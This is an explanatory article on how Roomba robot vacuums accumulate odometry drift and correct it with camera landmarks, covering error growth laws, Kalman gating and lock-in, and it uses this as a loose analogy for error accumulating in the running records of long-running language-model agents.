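# Roomba drift and landmark correction as a model for detecting accumulated error in long-running AI agents

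## How does a Roomba know where it is, and what is the comparison with an AI agent?

The Roomba is a robot vacuum cleaner that iRobot has sold since 2002. Models with a navigation camera estimate their position by adding up small measured movements. Each measurement is slightly off, and the errors add up to a growing gap between the estimated and true positions, called drift. To correct drift, the robot's software looks for things the camera has recorded before, such as the corner of a picture frame, and compares the position they imply with its running estimate. Software agents built on language models also keep a running account of their work, and on long jobs that account may accumulate errors in a similar way.

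Early Roombas didn't track their position. They moved more or less at random and changed direction when their sensors detected an obstacle or the top of a staircase, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Roomba Now Sees and Maps a Home* (2015). The Roomba 980, which went on sale in September 2015 at $899, was the first iRobot consumer product with visual simultaneous localization and mapping (vSLAM), which uses a camera to build a map while locating the robot within it. In its launch announcement, iRobot (2015) promised that the robot would clean open floor in parallel lines for up to two hours, drive back to its dock to recharge, and then resume until it had covered a whole level of a home. Unlike random movement, driving each line beside the last one or resuming where it stopped requires the robot to have a decent estimate of its position.

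### Adding up small movements

What the software estimates is the robot's pose, meaning its position and heading. On a flat floor three numbers describe it: two coordinates and an angle. Odometry is the measurement of how far and in what direction the robot has just moved. Dead reckoning is the practice of adding each measured movement to the last estimate to get the present one. With d for the distance just covered, one update runs:

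new heading = old heading + measured turn
new x = old x + d × cos(new heading)
new y = old y + d × sin(new heading)

A robot that starts at (0, 0), drives one metre along the x-axis, turns left 90 degrees and drives two metres ends up at (1, 2), facing along the y-axis. This calculation uses no information about the room. Each update starts from the previous estimate, so an early error stays in all later estimates unless outside information corrects it.

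*Systems and Methods for Use of Optical Odometry Sensors* (Romanov, Case and colleagues, 2016), iRobot's patent application 2016/0144511, gives a detailed design for measuring the robot's movement. The main odometry sensor is a small camera in a recess in the robot's underside, 40 to 60 mm above the floor. It takes over a thousand frames a second, each 22 pixels square, of a patch of floor about 1 mm by 1 mm. The software compares each frame with the previous one and infers the robot's movement from how far the visible texture has shifted, a technique called optical flow. Roomba product manager Melissa O'Dea said in Reviewed's *The New Roomba Can Clean a Whole Floor of Your Home* that the shipped sensor "works almost like a computer mouse".

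The robot's speed explains the high frame rate. *Systems and Methods for Performing Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (Munich, Romanov and colleagues, 2017), iRobot's companion application on the robot's other camera, gives a preferred driving speed of about 306 mm a second. At a thousand frames a second, the robot covers about 0.3 mm between frames, so roughly two-thirds of each tiny patch is still in view for the software to match. At a hundred frames a second, the robot would move three patch widths between frames, and consecutive images would not overlap. Two hours of continuous driving at the higher rate would mean adding up more than seven million frame-to-frame comparisons.

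A desk mouse stays at a fixed height above the desk, but a Roomba's height above the floor changes as its wheels sink into carpet and its body tilts over the join between two floors. With an ordinary lens, a closer floor would look magnified, and the sensor would register the same movement as a longer one. Romanov and colleagues avoid this with a telecentric lens, which has a depth of field of about 20 mm and a magnification that does not change with distance. They also put four LEDs around the lens, because carpet strands cast shadows under a single lamp.

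The floor camera needs visible texture, so it works well on wood grain but poorly on smooth ceramic tile. On smooth floors like this, the robot relies instead on wheel odometers, which measure rotation and convert it to distance. On deep carpet, though, the wheels slip, and the nap can steer the robot off a straight line. The two sensors may therefore fail on different floors, with the wheels still giving decent readings on polished tile and the camera still working on a thick rug. A gyroscope supplies the robot's heading. In some versions it is part of an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which also contains an accelerometer and can detect whether the robot is moving.

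### Why the floor sensor is not the whole story

In the patent application's claims, the software estimates distance from the floor camera and direction from the gyroscope, then combines the two into a new pose. Romanov and colleagues note that the floor camera's data may also include direction, but in some configurations it does not. Popular accounts of the 980 simplify this. CIO's *iRobot’s new Roomba 980 vacuum features room-mapping technology and Wi-Fi* and Detwiler's (2019) *Cracking Open the Roomba 980 robot vacuum*, a teardown first published in 2016, both describe the floor camera as measuring the distance and direction of travel.

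A floor camera, like a computer mouse, measures movement along its own two axes, forward and sideways. If you turn a mouse 90 degrees on the desk, "forward" points in a different direction, but the readings look the same as before. Similarly, the camera can register that the robot slid a little to the left while driving forward, but its readings don't reliably show which way the robot faces in the room. Munich and colleagues use the floor sensor to detect drift, when the robot slides off its line, and use the gyroscope to measure heading.

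So drift is an error in the combined estimate, not in the floor sensor alone. If the floor camera measures distance perfectly but the heading is wrong by one degree, then after a straight run of five metres the robot is about 9 cm to the side of where the software places it. A better floor camera would not reduce that error. How fast such errors grow over a long run depends on which quantity is wrong.

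### What the upward camera looks for

The remedy in both applications is a second camera, set under the robot's top surface and tilted about 30 degrees above the horizontal. From ten feet away, it captures the part of a wall between roughly 1.2 and 14 feet above the floor. The tilt points the camera at things that rarely move, such as door frames and pictures. Munich and colleagues name chairs, bins and pets, which do move, as poor material for navigation. CIO's account lists chair legs among the features that the 980 maps. That may well be true, since the camera also captures low objects at close range, but the tilt is not meant for them.

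In the application, a landmark is a collection of visual features with a particular three-dimensional structure, such as the top corner of a picture frame. To make a new landmark, the software takes at least two images as the robot drives, finds the same features in each, and uses their shift between images to work out how far away each one is. It then stores an image, the features, their three-dimensional structure and a landmark pose, which is the robot's estimate of its own pose when the camera took that image.

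The camera's upward tilt helps the robot judge distance. When a camera drives straight towards an object in the middle of its view, the object gets bigger but hardly shifts, so its distance is hard to judge. If the camera is tilted upward, the same object moves up the image as the robot approaches. Munich and colleagues tested this in a simulated room with a picture of a cheetah on one wall and a zebra on another, driving the robot towards the corner between them. With a 30-degree tilt, the error in the position estimate fell considerably along the direction of travel and only slightly from side to side. The geometry behind the result is sound, but a single simulated room with unusually busy walls is a weak test.

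To recognize a landmark, the software compares the features in a new image with those in its database. If enough of them match a stored landmark, it calculates the position from which the stored structure would look as it does in the new image. This gives the robot's pose relative to the landmark pose. The SLAM software combines this with the previous estimate and the odometry to produce a corrected pose, and then updates the map.

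The check is somewhat circular, because the robot drew the map using its own estimates of position. It is still useful because a landmark recorded in the first minute of a clean carries only the error that had built up by then. When the robot returns to that landmark an hour later, the software can compare a position estimate containing an hour of error with one containing very little.

The upward camera is slower than the floor camera. Munich and colleagues mention a processing rate of three frames a second, or an image for every 20 cm of travel, and prefer about three new landmarks per foot. The camera can also stop working in a dark room or under a sofa, which leaves the robot with only dead reckoning. MIT Technology Review reported that the 980 could carry on with its camera covered, for instance by a cat riding on top, because it combined the camera with other sensors. While the camera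 was covered, though, the robot had nothing to correct the error building up in its position estimate.

### The figure 12 process, step by step

Figure 12 of the Romanov application is a flow chart for combining fast sensors that drift with a slow sensor that does not. The process loops until cleaning is finished.

1. The software collects the high-frequency readings from the wheels, the floor camera and the IMU, and compares the wheel and floor-camera readings with those of the IMU.

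2. It looks at the floor camera's quality score, which the application calls SQUAL and which can reflect how many usable features the sensor has found in the image. If the score is below a threshold, the software ignores the floor camera and relies on the other sensors. It may also sound or display a warning that something is blocking the lens, and prompt the owner to clean out the recess.

3. It compares the wheels with the IMU. If the wheels are turning while the IMU registers no movement, the robot is probably slipping or stuck on top of something, and the software ignores the wheels. It does the same if neither source registers any motion.

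4. If both register movement, it checks whether the IMU shows that the robot has strayed from its initial heading. If so, the software sets aside both the wheel and the floor-camera data and gets a pose from the upward camera.

5. If the IMU shows no such deviation, the software updates the position from the wheels and the floor camera together. It then checks how much time has passed. Once a threshold duration is over, it gets a pose from the upward camera anyway, although nothing has looked wrong.

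6. Where the camera's pose and the local estimate agree, the loop carries on. Where they disagree, the software ignores, adjusts or resets the local estimate.

Steps 2 to 4 cross-check the robot's onboard instruments, which measure only its own motion. These checks work when one instrument fails in a way that another does not. For example, wheels spinning on a slippery floor can be detected because the accelerometer registers nothing. The checks are much weaker against an error that leaves the instruments in agreement. If a gyroscope's zero point has drifted slightly, it registers a very slow curve as a straight line. The robot then heads for the wrong side of the room while every reading remains plausible, because the wheels are turning, the floor texture is sharp, and the heading looks steady.

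The timed check in step 5 covers that case. Romanov and colleagues say it is meant to ensure that the robot has not drifted significantly despite what the IMU reports. It runs on a timer, whether or not anything seems wrong. This part of the design matters most for the comparison with AI agents, because a check triggered only by warnings would miss an error that produces none.

The application does not give figures for the threshold duration or for how far apart the two poses must be to count as disagreeing. It also does not define "ignore", "adjust" and "reset" or give a rule for choosing among them. A natural reading is that the software can discard the suspect odometry, shift the estimate part of the way towards the camera's pose, or replace the estimate with the camera's pose and add later movements to that. A full reset corrects a large error at once but relies entirely on a single camera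 reading, while a partial adjustment is slower but less affected by a bad reading.

Every branch in Figure 12 favors the camera over the odometry, at least to some extent. No branch covers the case where the odometry is right and the camera has matched the wrong doorframe, so tests that accept or reject a landmark have to come from elsewhere in the navigation software.

### How far to trust a patent

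A patent application shows a design that a company wanted to protect, but it doesn't prove what the shipped product's software does. The Romanov application repeatedly uses "optionally" and "in implementations", and it ends with the usual warning that its specifics are examples, not limits. iRobot filed it on 16 September 2015, the day it announced the 980, so the two are probably connected, but the timing doesn't show which of the options ended up in the robot.

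The hardware mostly matches. Detwiler took apart a Roomba 980 and found more than 15 sensors, including wheel odometry sensors, a new floor-tracking sensor and a low-resolution camera for navigation. Detwiler's list has no gyroscope, but a gyroscope is a small chip on a circuit board and easy to miss. A teardown can't reveal thresholds or flow charts.

The 980's mapping seems to have been simpler than that of the robots Munich and colleagues describe, which store persistent maps with separate sets of landmarks for different light conditions and even different seasons. According to Detwiler, the 980 made a new map at the start of every clean and kept it for up to 90 minutes if it had to recharge partway, so its landmarks lasted for only one job. The process in figure 12 is therefore better treated as a worked example of how engineers at iRobot thought about the problem than as a description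 of the 980's code.

Roombas now navigate by LiDAR, which measures distances with reflected laser light. iRobot introduced it to Roombas with the 2025 range, according to T3's *iRobot launches new Roomba robot vacuum series*, and all five robots that iRobot (2026) announced in July 2026 use it.

### The comparison with an AI agent

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools. The model reads the task and the record so far, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a file, receives the result as text, and chooses again. The amount of text it can take in at once is limited, and this limit is called its context window. When a long job outgrows the window, the software replaces older text with a summary, or the model saves notes and reads them back later.

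Such an agent acts on a belief state, which is its estimate of the current state of the world given everything it has seen and done. The part about the agent itself is its self-map, which covers what it has done, what it may do and what setting it is in. Entries on the self-map include "I have already sent the email" and "this is only a test server".

Each new summary builds on the last one, much as each new pose builds on the last pose, so a mistake can carry over. But a pose is only three numbers, and its error can be measured in centimetres. It is far from obvious that mistakes in a belief state, which is a large collection of claims, add up in a similar way. An agent also has no upward camera, so it would need an anchor, meaning a source outside its own running account that can confirm or contradict a belief, such as the file itself instead of a note about the file, or the person who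 set the job.

No study has tested the Roomba comparison directly. The question is whether long-running agents accumulate errors about the world and themselves, as a Roomba does about its position and heading, and whether periodic checks against a fixed reference can reveal those errors.

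## How fast does the error grow, and what does a landmark do to it?

How fast dead-reckoning error grows depends on which measurement is wrong and whether it is wrong in the same way each time. The arithmetic is easiest for a straight run of 100 metres, which the software adds up from 1,000 steps of 10 cm. The run takes about five and a half minutes at 306 mm a second, the speed Munich and colleagues prefer.

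### Three growth laws

Suppose first that each step is measured too long or too short at random, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical size of the error) of 1 mm, or 1% of the step. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel. Their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, so the standard deviation of the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 1,000 steps, it is 1 mm × √1,000, or about 3 cm.

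Now suppose the error in each step is still 1% but always in the same direction, because a wheel has worn slightly smaller than the size set in the software. The errors no longer cancel, so the total grows in proportion to distance and reaches 1 metre, about thirty times as much as before, even though no single step is any worse.

Heading errors build up in two stages. Say each step adds a random error of 0.1 degrees to the heading. The heading error is then a sum of independent errors, so it grows with the square root of the steps, to about 3.2 degrees. But on every step the robot also moves sideways from its estimated path, by the step length times the current heading error in radians. A heading error on the first step affects all 1,000 steps, while one on step 500 affects only the second half of the run. With d for the step length, σ for the heading error per step and e₁, e₂ and so on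 for the individual errors:

sideways error = d × (n·e₁ + (n−1)·e₂ + … + 1·eₙ)
variance = d²σ² × (1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ d²σ²n³/3
standard deviation ≈ d × σ × n^1.5 / √3

With d = 0.1 m, σ = 0.00175 radians and n = 1,000, the result is about 3.2 metres.

*Odometry Error Covariance Estimation for Two Wheel Robot Vehicles* (Kleeman, 1995) derives the same law from the errors of the two wheels. Errors in heading and in position along the path grow with the square root of the distance travelled, and sideways error grows with that distance to the power 1.5. Kleeman models only random errors, reasoning that calibration can in theory remove systematic ones.

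The error from a small constant bias in the heading measurement eventually exceeds all of these. If a gyroscope's zero point is off by 0.001 degrees per step, a hundredth of the random error above, the heading is wrong by 1 degree after 100 metres and the robot is 87 cm off to the side. This sideways error grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the run quadruples it.

| Error per 10 cm step | Grows with | After 100 m | After 200 m |
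|---|---|---|---|
| Random distance, 1% | n^0.5 | 3 cm along the path | 4.5 cm |
| Constant distance, 1% | n | 1 m along the path | 2 m |
| Random heading, 0.1° | n^1.5 | 3.2 m sideways | 9 m |
| Constant heading, 0.001° | n² | 0.87 m sideways | 3.5 m |

Heading errors cause most of the drift because a distance error adds to the robot's position error once, while a heading error adds to it on every later step. Random distance errors would have to be about 10 cm per step, as large as the steps themselves, to put the robot 3.2 metres out after 100 metres. The larger effect of heading errors is why the gyroscope matters so much in iRobot's design.

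### Why driving in rows helps

In a living room, a Roomba 980 would more realistically cover 100 metres by driving back and forth along twenty parallel rows of 5 metres each.

The constant 1% distance error now mostly disappears. The robot overestimates its progress by 5 cm on the way out and 5 cm on the way back, so the two errors cancel. The remaining error is 1% of the robot's distance from its starting point, however far it has driven. In a room 5 metres square, that is at most about 7 cm.

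Random heading errors also do much less harm. A robot whose heading is a degree too far to the left strays towards one side of the room on the way out and towards the other on the way back. Ignoring the turns and the short moves between rows, the same calculation gives a sideways error of about 16 cm after twenty rows, compared with 3.2 metres on the straight run. But the heading is still off by about 3.2 degrees, so the rows slowly tilt relative to the walls.

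Errors in the turns have a larger effect. Suppose the gyroscope reads every turn 1% short, so the robot turns 181.8 degrees instead of 180. It turns left at one end of the room and right at the other, so its heading is correct again after two turns. But between those turns it drives a whole row 1.8 degrees off course and ends up 16 cm to the side. Every return row adds another 16 cm in the same direction, or about 1.6 metres after ten. The back-and-forth rows therefore cancel only part of a systematic error, and how much they cancel depends on where in the pattern the error occurs.

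*Linearized Error Propagation in Odometry* (Kelly, 2004) gives a general solution for how systematic and random odometry errors propagate, assuming the errors are small. The solution includes zeros and characteristic responses to symmetric inputs, so odometry error need not grow steadily with every metre driven.

### Drift measured on real Roombas

The worked example uses made-up error rates. Tribelhorn and Dodds measured real ones at Harvey Mudd College for *Evaluating the Roomba*, using early Roombas that had wheel odometry but no navigation camera. They controlled the unmodified robots through the serial port and compared the odometry with where the robots actually went.

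The robots pulled strongly to one side. When the researchers told a Roomba to drive its widest curve for 15 seconds at 20 cm a second, it turned 80 degrees in one direction but only 30 degrees in the other, even though the odometry readings for the two curves were the same. Driving in rows would not cancel this error, because the pull shifts the heading towards the same side in both left and right turns.

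In 18 runs on two robots from different manufacturing batches, the raw odometry had an error of 11.5% in distance and 12.4% in angle. Tribelhorn and Dodds reduced these errors to 2.9% and 6.1% by fitting one number for each robot, which described how far it veered to one side. Much of the error was therefore systematic, which is consistent with Kleeman's model, but about half of the angle error remained after calibration.

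A longer test in a hallway went worse. After 15 bumps into the walls, with the robot about 10 metres from its start, the raw odometry had veered far to the right and the corrected odometry nearly as far to the left. The bumps may have caused part of this error. When a Roomba hits an obstacle, it often slips and rotates as it pushes forward. Tribelhorn and Dodds found that the odometry does not measure this rotation, so calibrating the wheels cannot correct for it.

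These were cheap robots with no gyroscope in the odometry, so the numbers are a poor guide to the 980. *Minimalist Visual Inertial Odometry* (Pasti, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what a floor sensor and a gyroscope can do together. Its robot used four light sensors behind patterned masks instead of a floor camera, and took its heading from a gyroscope. It drove for 87 minutes over 920 metres of indoor and outdoor ground. On average, its estimated endpoint was off by 0.60% of the distance driven, compared with 1.55% for wheel encoders combined with an inertial measurement unit. The reference paths came from a conventional high-resolution camera system, which also has some error.

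Percentages like these are convenient, but they can mislead because only the constant distance error grows in proportion to distance. Under the 1.5-power law, a robot that is off by 1% after 100 metres of straight driving would be off by 1.4% after 200 metres. The same robot could have a far lower percentage error on a route that doubles back.

### What a landmark sighting does

Dead reckoning alone only ever makes the estimate less certain. A landmark sighting brings in a second measurement of the same quantity, and the software can combine the two. In one dimension, let P be the variance of the current estimate and R the variance of the position that the landmark implies. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, the best combination is:

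gain = P / (P + R)
new estimate = old estimate + gain × (landmark position − old estimate)
new variance = PR / (P + R)

The gain sets how far the estimate moves towards the landmark reading. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, derive the general form by multiplying two bell curves, which produces a narrower one between them. This general form is the correction step of the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a motion estimate with sensor readings.

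If an estimate is uncertain by 30 cm and a landmark measurement by 10 cm, P is 900 and R is 100. The new variance is 90, so the new uncertainty is about 9.5 cm. The gain is 0.9, so if the robot estimates that it is 2.00 metres from a wall and the landmark implies 2.40 metres, the corrected estimate is 2.36 metres. This is a precise version of the "adjust" option in the Romanov application.

The combined estimate is always less uncertain than either measurement alone, but the sighting helps most when the robot has drifted a long way. Early in a clean, when dead reckoning is still accurate to 3 cm, the same landmark has a gain of only 0.08 and reduces the uncertainty to 2.9 cm.

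The formula also assumes that P and R are correct. It can't account for a landmark that the robot stored at an already wrong pose, and it would blend in a completely mistaken match unless a separate threshold, the gate, rejected it first.

### The sawtooth

With repeated landmark sightings, the robot's position uncertainty follows a sawtooth, growing as it drives and dropping at each sighting. Suppose the robot starts with a perfectly known pose and has the same random heading errors of 0.1 degrees per step. After about 21 metres of straight driving, or a little over a minute, its sideways uncertainty reaches 30 cm. Sighting a landmark accurate to 10 cm reduces that to 9.5 cm. If the sighting also corrects the heading, the uncertainty grows to about 31 cm over the next 21 metres, and the next sighting brings it back to 9.5 cm. Repeated sightings keep it in this range however long the robot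 drives, whereas without landmarks it would have reached 3.2 metres by the end of the run.

The software must correct the heading as well as the position. After 21 metres the heading is uncertain by about 1.4 degrees. If the software corrected only the position, that heading error would add about half a metre of sideways uncertainty over the next 21 metres, and the second peak in uncertainty would be twice as high as the first.

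A position measurement also gives information about heading, because a robot that has ended up left of its estimated path has probably been pointing too far left. Kleeman calculated that, for two wheels with equal random errors, the correlation between heading error and sideways error on a straight run is about 0.87. A perfect sideways measurement would therefore halve the uncertainty in heading, if the software kept track of the correlation. A Roomba with a camera doesn't have to infer heading from position, because a recognized landmark gives the whole pose, including the heading.

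The sawtooth shows the expected error, which may differ from the actual error on a particular run. If dead reckoning happens to be exactly right and the camera reading is off by 10 cm, the correction makes the estimate worse. Corrections help on average because the camera's errors don't build up from one sighting to the next.

*Mobile Robot Localization via Indoor Positioning System and Odometry Fusion* (2025) compared wheel odometry, an indoor positioning system and a combination of the two against a robot's true path. The odometry was smooth but had drifted significantly by the end. The positioning system's readings jumped around but didn't drift. The combination used the odometry to smooth out the jumps and the positioning system to stop the drift.

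### Evidence from homes, tunnels and hallways

The closest example to a vacuum cleaner in a home comes from a patent from Evolution Robotics, which iRobot bought in 2012. *Systems and methods for using multiple hypotheses* (Karlsson, Pirjanian and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot driving around a furnished apartment with wheel odometry and an inexpensive 640 × 480 colour camera. The path from dead reckoning alone was close to the true path after one pass but far off after about six. The vSLAM software's estimate stayed close to the true path under the same conditions.

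The camera's measurements were accurate to about 10 cm, and Karlsson and colleagues report that the software could keep the pose estimate more accurate than that even over long distances. The variance formula predicts this, since the combined uncertainty is always below that of the landmark reading. The software keeps around 200 guesses, each with its own pose and map, rather than applying the formula to a single estimate. When the robot recognizes a landmark, the software moves some guesses forward by odometry and scores them against the landmark, then places the others using the landmark and scores them against the odometry.

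The apartment example is useful mainly as an illustration. It is one drawing of one apartment, in a document written to secure a patent, and it gives no number for the dead-reckoning error.

In *Envisioning the Roomba as AI Resource*, Tribelhorn and Dodds (2006) tested landmarks on a Roomba. They attached a laptop and a webcam to the robot, put coloured paper on the walls of a hallway, and steered the robot with a joystick. When the red paper came into the camera's view for the second time, the software's uncertainty about the paper's position fell significantly. Each landmark had its own colour, so the test avoided the hard problem of telling similar-looking places apart.

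*Conceptual Evaluation of Deep Visual Stereo Odometry* (2025) describes tests closer to the 100-metre example, in which MARWIN, a radiation-monitoring robot, drove a 100-metre path with a turnaround in a particle accelerator tunnel. Wheel odometry drifted, but it placed the start and end points considerably closer together than the robot's stereo camera did, apparently because the wheels measured the turnaround better. This is consistent with heading errors causing most of the drift. The researchers then adjusted the entire path to fit sightings of landmarks along the tunnel. This removed the drift relative to the landmarks, but the corrected path as a whole was still noticeably offset to one side.

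The largest reported gain comes from Zhu, Oskiper and colleagues (2007), in *Ten-Fold Improvement in Visual Odometry Using Landmark Matching*. They put the error of existing visual odometry systems at roughly 1% to 5% of the distance travelled, or 10 to 50 metres over a kilometre. Their own system, with two pairs of stereo cameras and a cheap inertial measurement unit, reduced this to close to 0.1% and could locate a user to within 1 metre over a kilometre. It did so indoors and outdoors, on routes with stairs, opening doors and people or objects moving in front of the cameras.

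That improvement came partly from recognizing old places and partly from tracking landmarks from one frame to the next, which Zhu and colleagues used to reduce the error in each new pose. In the sawtooth pattern, frame-to-frame tracking slows the rise in error, and recognizing an old place brings the error back down. The headline figure combines both effects, so it doesn't show how much a robot would gain from recognizing old places alone.

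## How can the robot tell that its estimate is wrong?

The correction formula moves the estimate towards any landmark reading, however far apart the two are. This works well while the errors in both are of the expected size. But if someone has carried the robot into another room, or the camera has matched the wrong picture frame, blending the two positions makes the correct one less accurate. To catch these cases, the software has to decide when the gap between the estimate and the reading is too large to be ordinary drift.

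### Scoring a disagreement

The test starts from the innovation, which is the difference between what a sensor reports and what the current estimate predicted it would report. Some innovation is normal, because both the estimate and the landmark reading contain errors. If those errors are independent, with variances P and R as before, the innovation has a variance of their sum, S:

innovation = landmark position − estimated position
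S = P + R
score = innovation² / S

If P and R are correct and the errors follow bell curves, the score follows a chi-square distribution, which describes the square of a bell-curve error measured in standard deviations. In one dimension, the score exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time, so the software can use 6.63 as its gate, the threshold above which it treats a measurement as an error and ignores it. For a position on a floor, which has two coordinates, the 1% threshold is 9.21.

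In the earlier example, the estimate is uncertain by 30 cm and the landmark is accurate to 10 cm, so P is 900, R is 100 and S is 1,000. If the landmark puts the robot 50 cm from its estimated position, the score is 2,500 / 1,000, or 2.5. Ordinary errors would produce a disagreement at least that large about one time in nine, so the software accepts the reading. With a gain of 0.9, it moves the estimate by 45 cm. If the landmark was right, the software has corrected most of a half-metre error without flagging it as abnormal.

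A disagreement of 1.2 metres scores 14.4. Ordinary errors would produce one that large only about once in 7,000 sightings, so the software flags it. In this example, the software flags any disagreement larger than 81 cm.

A 1% threshold also rejects some good readings. At three images a second, the rate Munich and colleagues mention, a robot with a known landmark always in view would lose nearly two good readings a minute. This hardly matters, because the next image arrives a third of a second later.

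### How an overconfident estimate locks itself in

The test relies on P, the software's own figure for its uncertainty. Suppose the software wrongly puts that uncertainty at 5 cm. P is now 25 and S is 125, so the same 50 cm disagreement scores 20. The gate rejects the reading, even though the landmark is correct and the robot really is half a metre out. It will probably reject the next reading for the same reason. This failure is called lock-in, where the software is so confident in a wrong estimate that it rejects the readings that would correct it.

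The dividing line has shrunk from 81 cm to 29 cm. If the real uncertainty is still 30 cm, the gate will reject more than a third of correct sightings instead of 1%. Removing the gate would only partly help, because the gain also depends on P. With P at 25, the gain is 0.2, so the software would move the estimate by only 10 of the 50 cm.

Lock-in may end by itself, since P grows as the robot drives. If the robot starts with a correct heading and has the random heading errors of 0.1 degrees per step used earlier, a stated uncertainty of 5 cm grows to about 17 cm after 14 metres. The gate then accepts a 50 cm disagreement again. But this works only if the software has the right figure for its sensor noise. If it assumes heading errors a tenth of their real size, the robot has to drive about 63 metres before the gate accepts the same disagreement, and by then drift has typically added another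 1.6 metres of error.

Making P very large doesn't work either. With a stated uncertainty of 1 metre, the gate accepts disagreements of up to 2.6 metres. A mistaken match two metres away would pass, and the software would move the estimate almost all the way to it.

*PadLoc* (2026), which describes a system for finding a position on a building's floor plan, reports lock-in as the one remaining drawback of its gate: a rare "confidently-wrong capture it cannot escape". The developers tried an escape valve that let one update through ungated after the gate had rejected everything in three updates in a row. The valve had one fewer success than the ordinary gate on the shorter test runs and the same number on the longer ones. Because lock-in is so rare, a difference of one run is little evidence of whether the valve would help a robot that was locked in.

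### Where the overconfidence comes from

Counting the same evidence several times is one cause of overconfidence. The formula for the new variance, PR / (P + R), uses only the variances of the previous estimate (P) and the measurement (R). It leaves out the innovation, which is the difference between the measurement and the estimate. An update therefore lowers the stated uncertainty by the same amount whether the measured landmark position is within a centimetre of the estimate or 80 cm away.

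Suppose the camera sees one landmark in four successive images, over about a second of driving, and the software treats these as four independent readings accurate to 10 cm. The stated uncertainty falls from 30 cm to 5 cm. But if the software stored that landmark half a metre from its true position, all four readings contain the same half-metre error. The estimate is now almost half a metre off, and because its stated uncertainty is only 5 cm, the gate will reject the next correctly stored landmark.

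*You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) measures overconfidence in four current filters that estimate position from laser scans, three of which also use inertial sensors. On 67 recorded tracks, the filters' reported variances were too small by a factor of 100 to 10 million, where a factor of 100 in variance is a factor of 10 in distance. The regions that should have contained the true position 90% of the time almost never did. In the worst case, in an urban tunnel, a filter's estimate was off by kilometres while its reported uncertainty was only centimetres.

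The main cause was similar to the one in the four-image example. These filters calculate their uncertainty from the number of laser points they match and a preset figure for the noise in each point. On one track, a filter matched about 5,700 points per scan and calculated an uncertainty of 0.7 mm, although its real error was about 6 cm. Errors in calibration, timing and the map shift all the points together, so matching more points does not average these errors out.

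These were laser systems, so the factors don't carry over to a vacuum cleaner with a camera. On the same track, the innovation showed a shared shift of only about 4 mm, which is more worrying for the innovation test. Rønning and colleagues explain that the missing error had built up in the map, and comparing a new scan with that map cannot reveal it. A robot that has drawn its map in the wrong place can therefore still get excellent scores on the innovation test.

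A different cause is that the extended Kalman filter (EKF), a version of the Kalman filter for motion that includes turning, approximates curved relationships with straight lines. Sansoni and Tosetti (2026), in *The SLAM Confidence Trap*, credit Castellanos and colleagues with showing in 2004 that these approximations make the filter's estimate of its own error too small when it builds a map and locates the robot at the same time.

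Heading is the main problem. If you rotated a whole house with the robot in it, the robot's view of its landmarks would stay the same. Sightings of landmarks that the robot mapped itself therefore cannot show which way the whole map is turned, and should not make the software more certain of it. But the EKF recalculates its approximations at a slightly different estimate each time, and it treats the small mismatches between them as information about heading. *A Transformation-based Consistent Estimation Framework* (2025) reviews research on this problem and calls the result spurious information along directions that the sensors cannot observe.

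In one simulation from *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015), the standard filter's calculated heading uncertainty shrank over time while its actual heading error moved outside the range that should have contained it 99% of the time. The landmarks' true positions were also outside their 99% regions. A redesigned filter avoided both problems, so this kind of overconfidence comes from the method and can be fixed.

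Better filters do not help much if nobody checks them. According to Sansoni and Tosetti, chi-square tests of a filter's stated uncertainty became rare after the field adopted benchmarks that score only the error in the estimated path. A filter can do well on such a benchmark and still give a useless value for P.

### Missed matches in the mines

The gate rejects a landmark after the software has matched it, but the software can also miss a correction earlier by never attempting the match. In loop closure, the robot recognizes a place it has visited before and uses the match to correct the path and the map. Comparing each new view with every old one is slow and produces more false matches, so many systems search only within a fixed radius of the robot's estimated position.

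Ebadi, Palieri and colleagues (2020), in *DARE-SLAM*, tested this approach with laser-equipped robots in underground mines. Once drift exceeds the search radius, the robot's true position lies outside the area the software searches. In one mine with long, featureless corridors, even their more accurate odometry drifted by an average of 7 metres for every 300 metres driven. At that rate, the error would exceed the 10-metre search radius used in their comparisons about 430 metres into the robot's 700-metre drive.

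In a coal mine in Beckley, West Virginia, a robot drove more than a kilometre and returned to its starting point. Two attempts with the 10-metre radius missed many loop closures and produced badly distorted maps. In the Eagle Mine in California, the combined map from two robots showed the same tunnel twice. This is lock-in again, but with no rejected reading to signal the error, because the software finds no match within the radius both when it misses a loop closure and when the robot enters a new part of the mine.

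A larger radius brings back the problems the limit was meant to avoid. When Ebadi and colleagues increased the radius from 5 to 20 metres in an office, the software had 10,920 possible loop closures to check, and false ones badly distorted the map.

They solved this by searching the robot's whole path without using the estimated pose. The software turns each laser scan into a small overhead map, 5 metres square, and compares its shape with the earlier ones. It skips featureless stretches of tunnel, where a match would mean little. When two maps look alike, it tries to line up the full scans. In both mines, this recovered loop closures that the fixed-radius search had missed.

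The software still uses odometry to check a loop closure after it has found a match. If the robot drives round a loop, the measured movements and the closure should together bring it back to where it started. The software rejects closures that leave too large a gap, so very bad odometry could still block a correct one. But at this stage the software can also compare the match with other closures.

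### Is the estimate wrong, or the landmark?

A high score shows that the estimate and the landmark are incompatible, given their stated uncertainties, but not which is wrong. Rønning and colleagues prove a similar result for two position estimators running side by side, assuming that their errors don't tend to go in opposite directions. If the estimators disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow, at least one must be overconfident, but the test cannot identify which. Agreement proves even less, because both may share the same error.

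iRobot's figure 12 process favours the camera when it disagrees with odometry, while a simple gate favours the estimate. The Evolution Robotics patent by Karlsson and colleagues takes a more careful approach. It first checks the quality of the landmark match with three tests:

- **Projection error.** The software calculates where the landmark's stored features should appear in the image if the proposed pose is right. The typical gap between those points and the observed ones must be less than about 3 pixels.
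- **Matching features.** At least 10 features in the image must match the stored landmark.
- **Floor slope.** The software solves for the robot's height as well as its position on the floor. The change in height divided by the horizontal distance from the landmark pose must be less than about 0.1. A solution that puts a vacuum cleaner 30 cm higher after a move of two metres fails, because its slope is 0.15.

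The software ignores any match that fails one of these tests. The tests don't use the robot's running position estimate, so a good match passes just as easily after five metres of drift as after none. This avoids lock-in at the first stage. The tests are less useful when two places look alike, since the wrong door frame may match very well.

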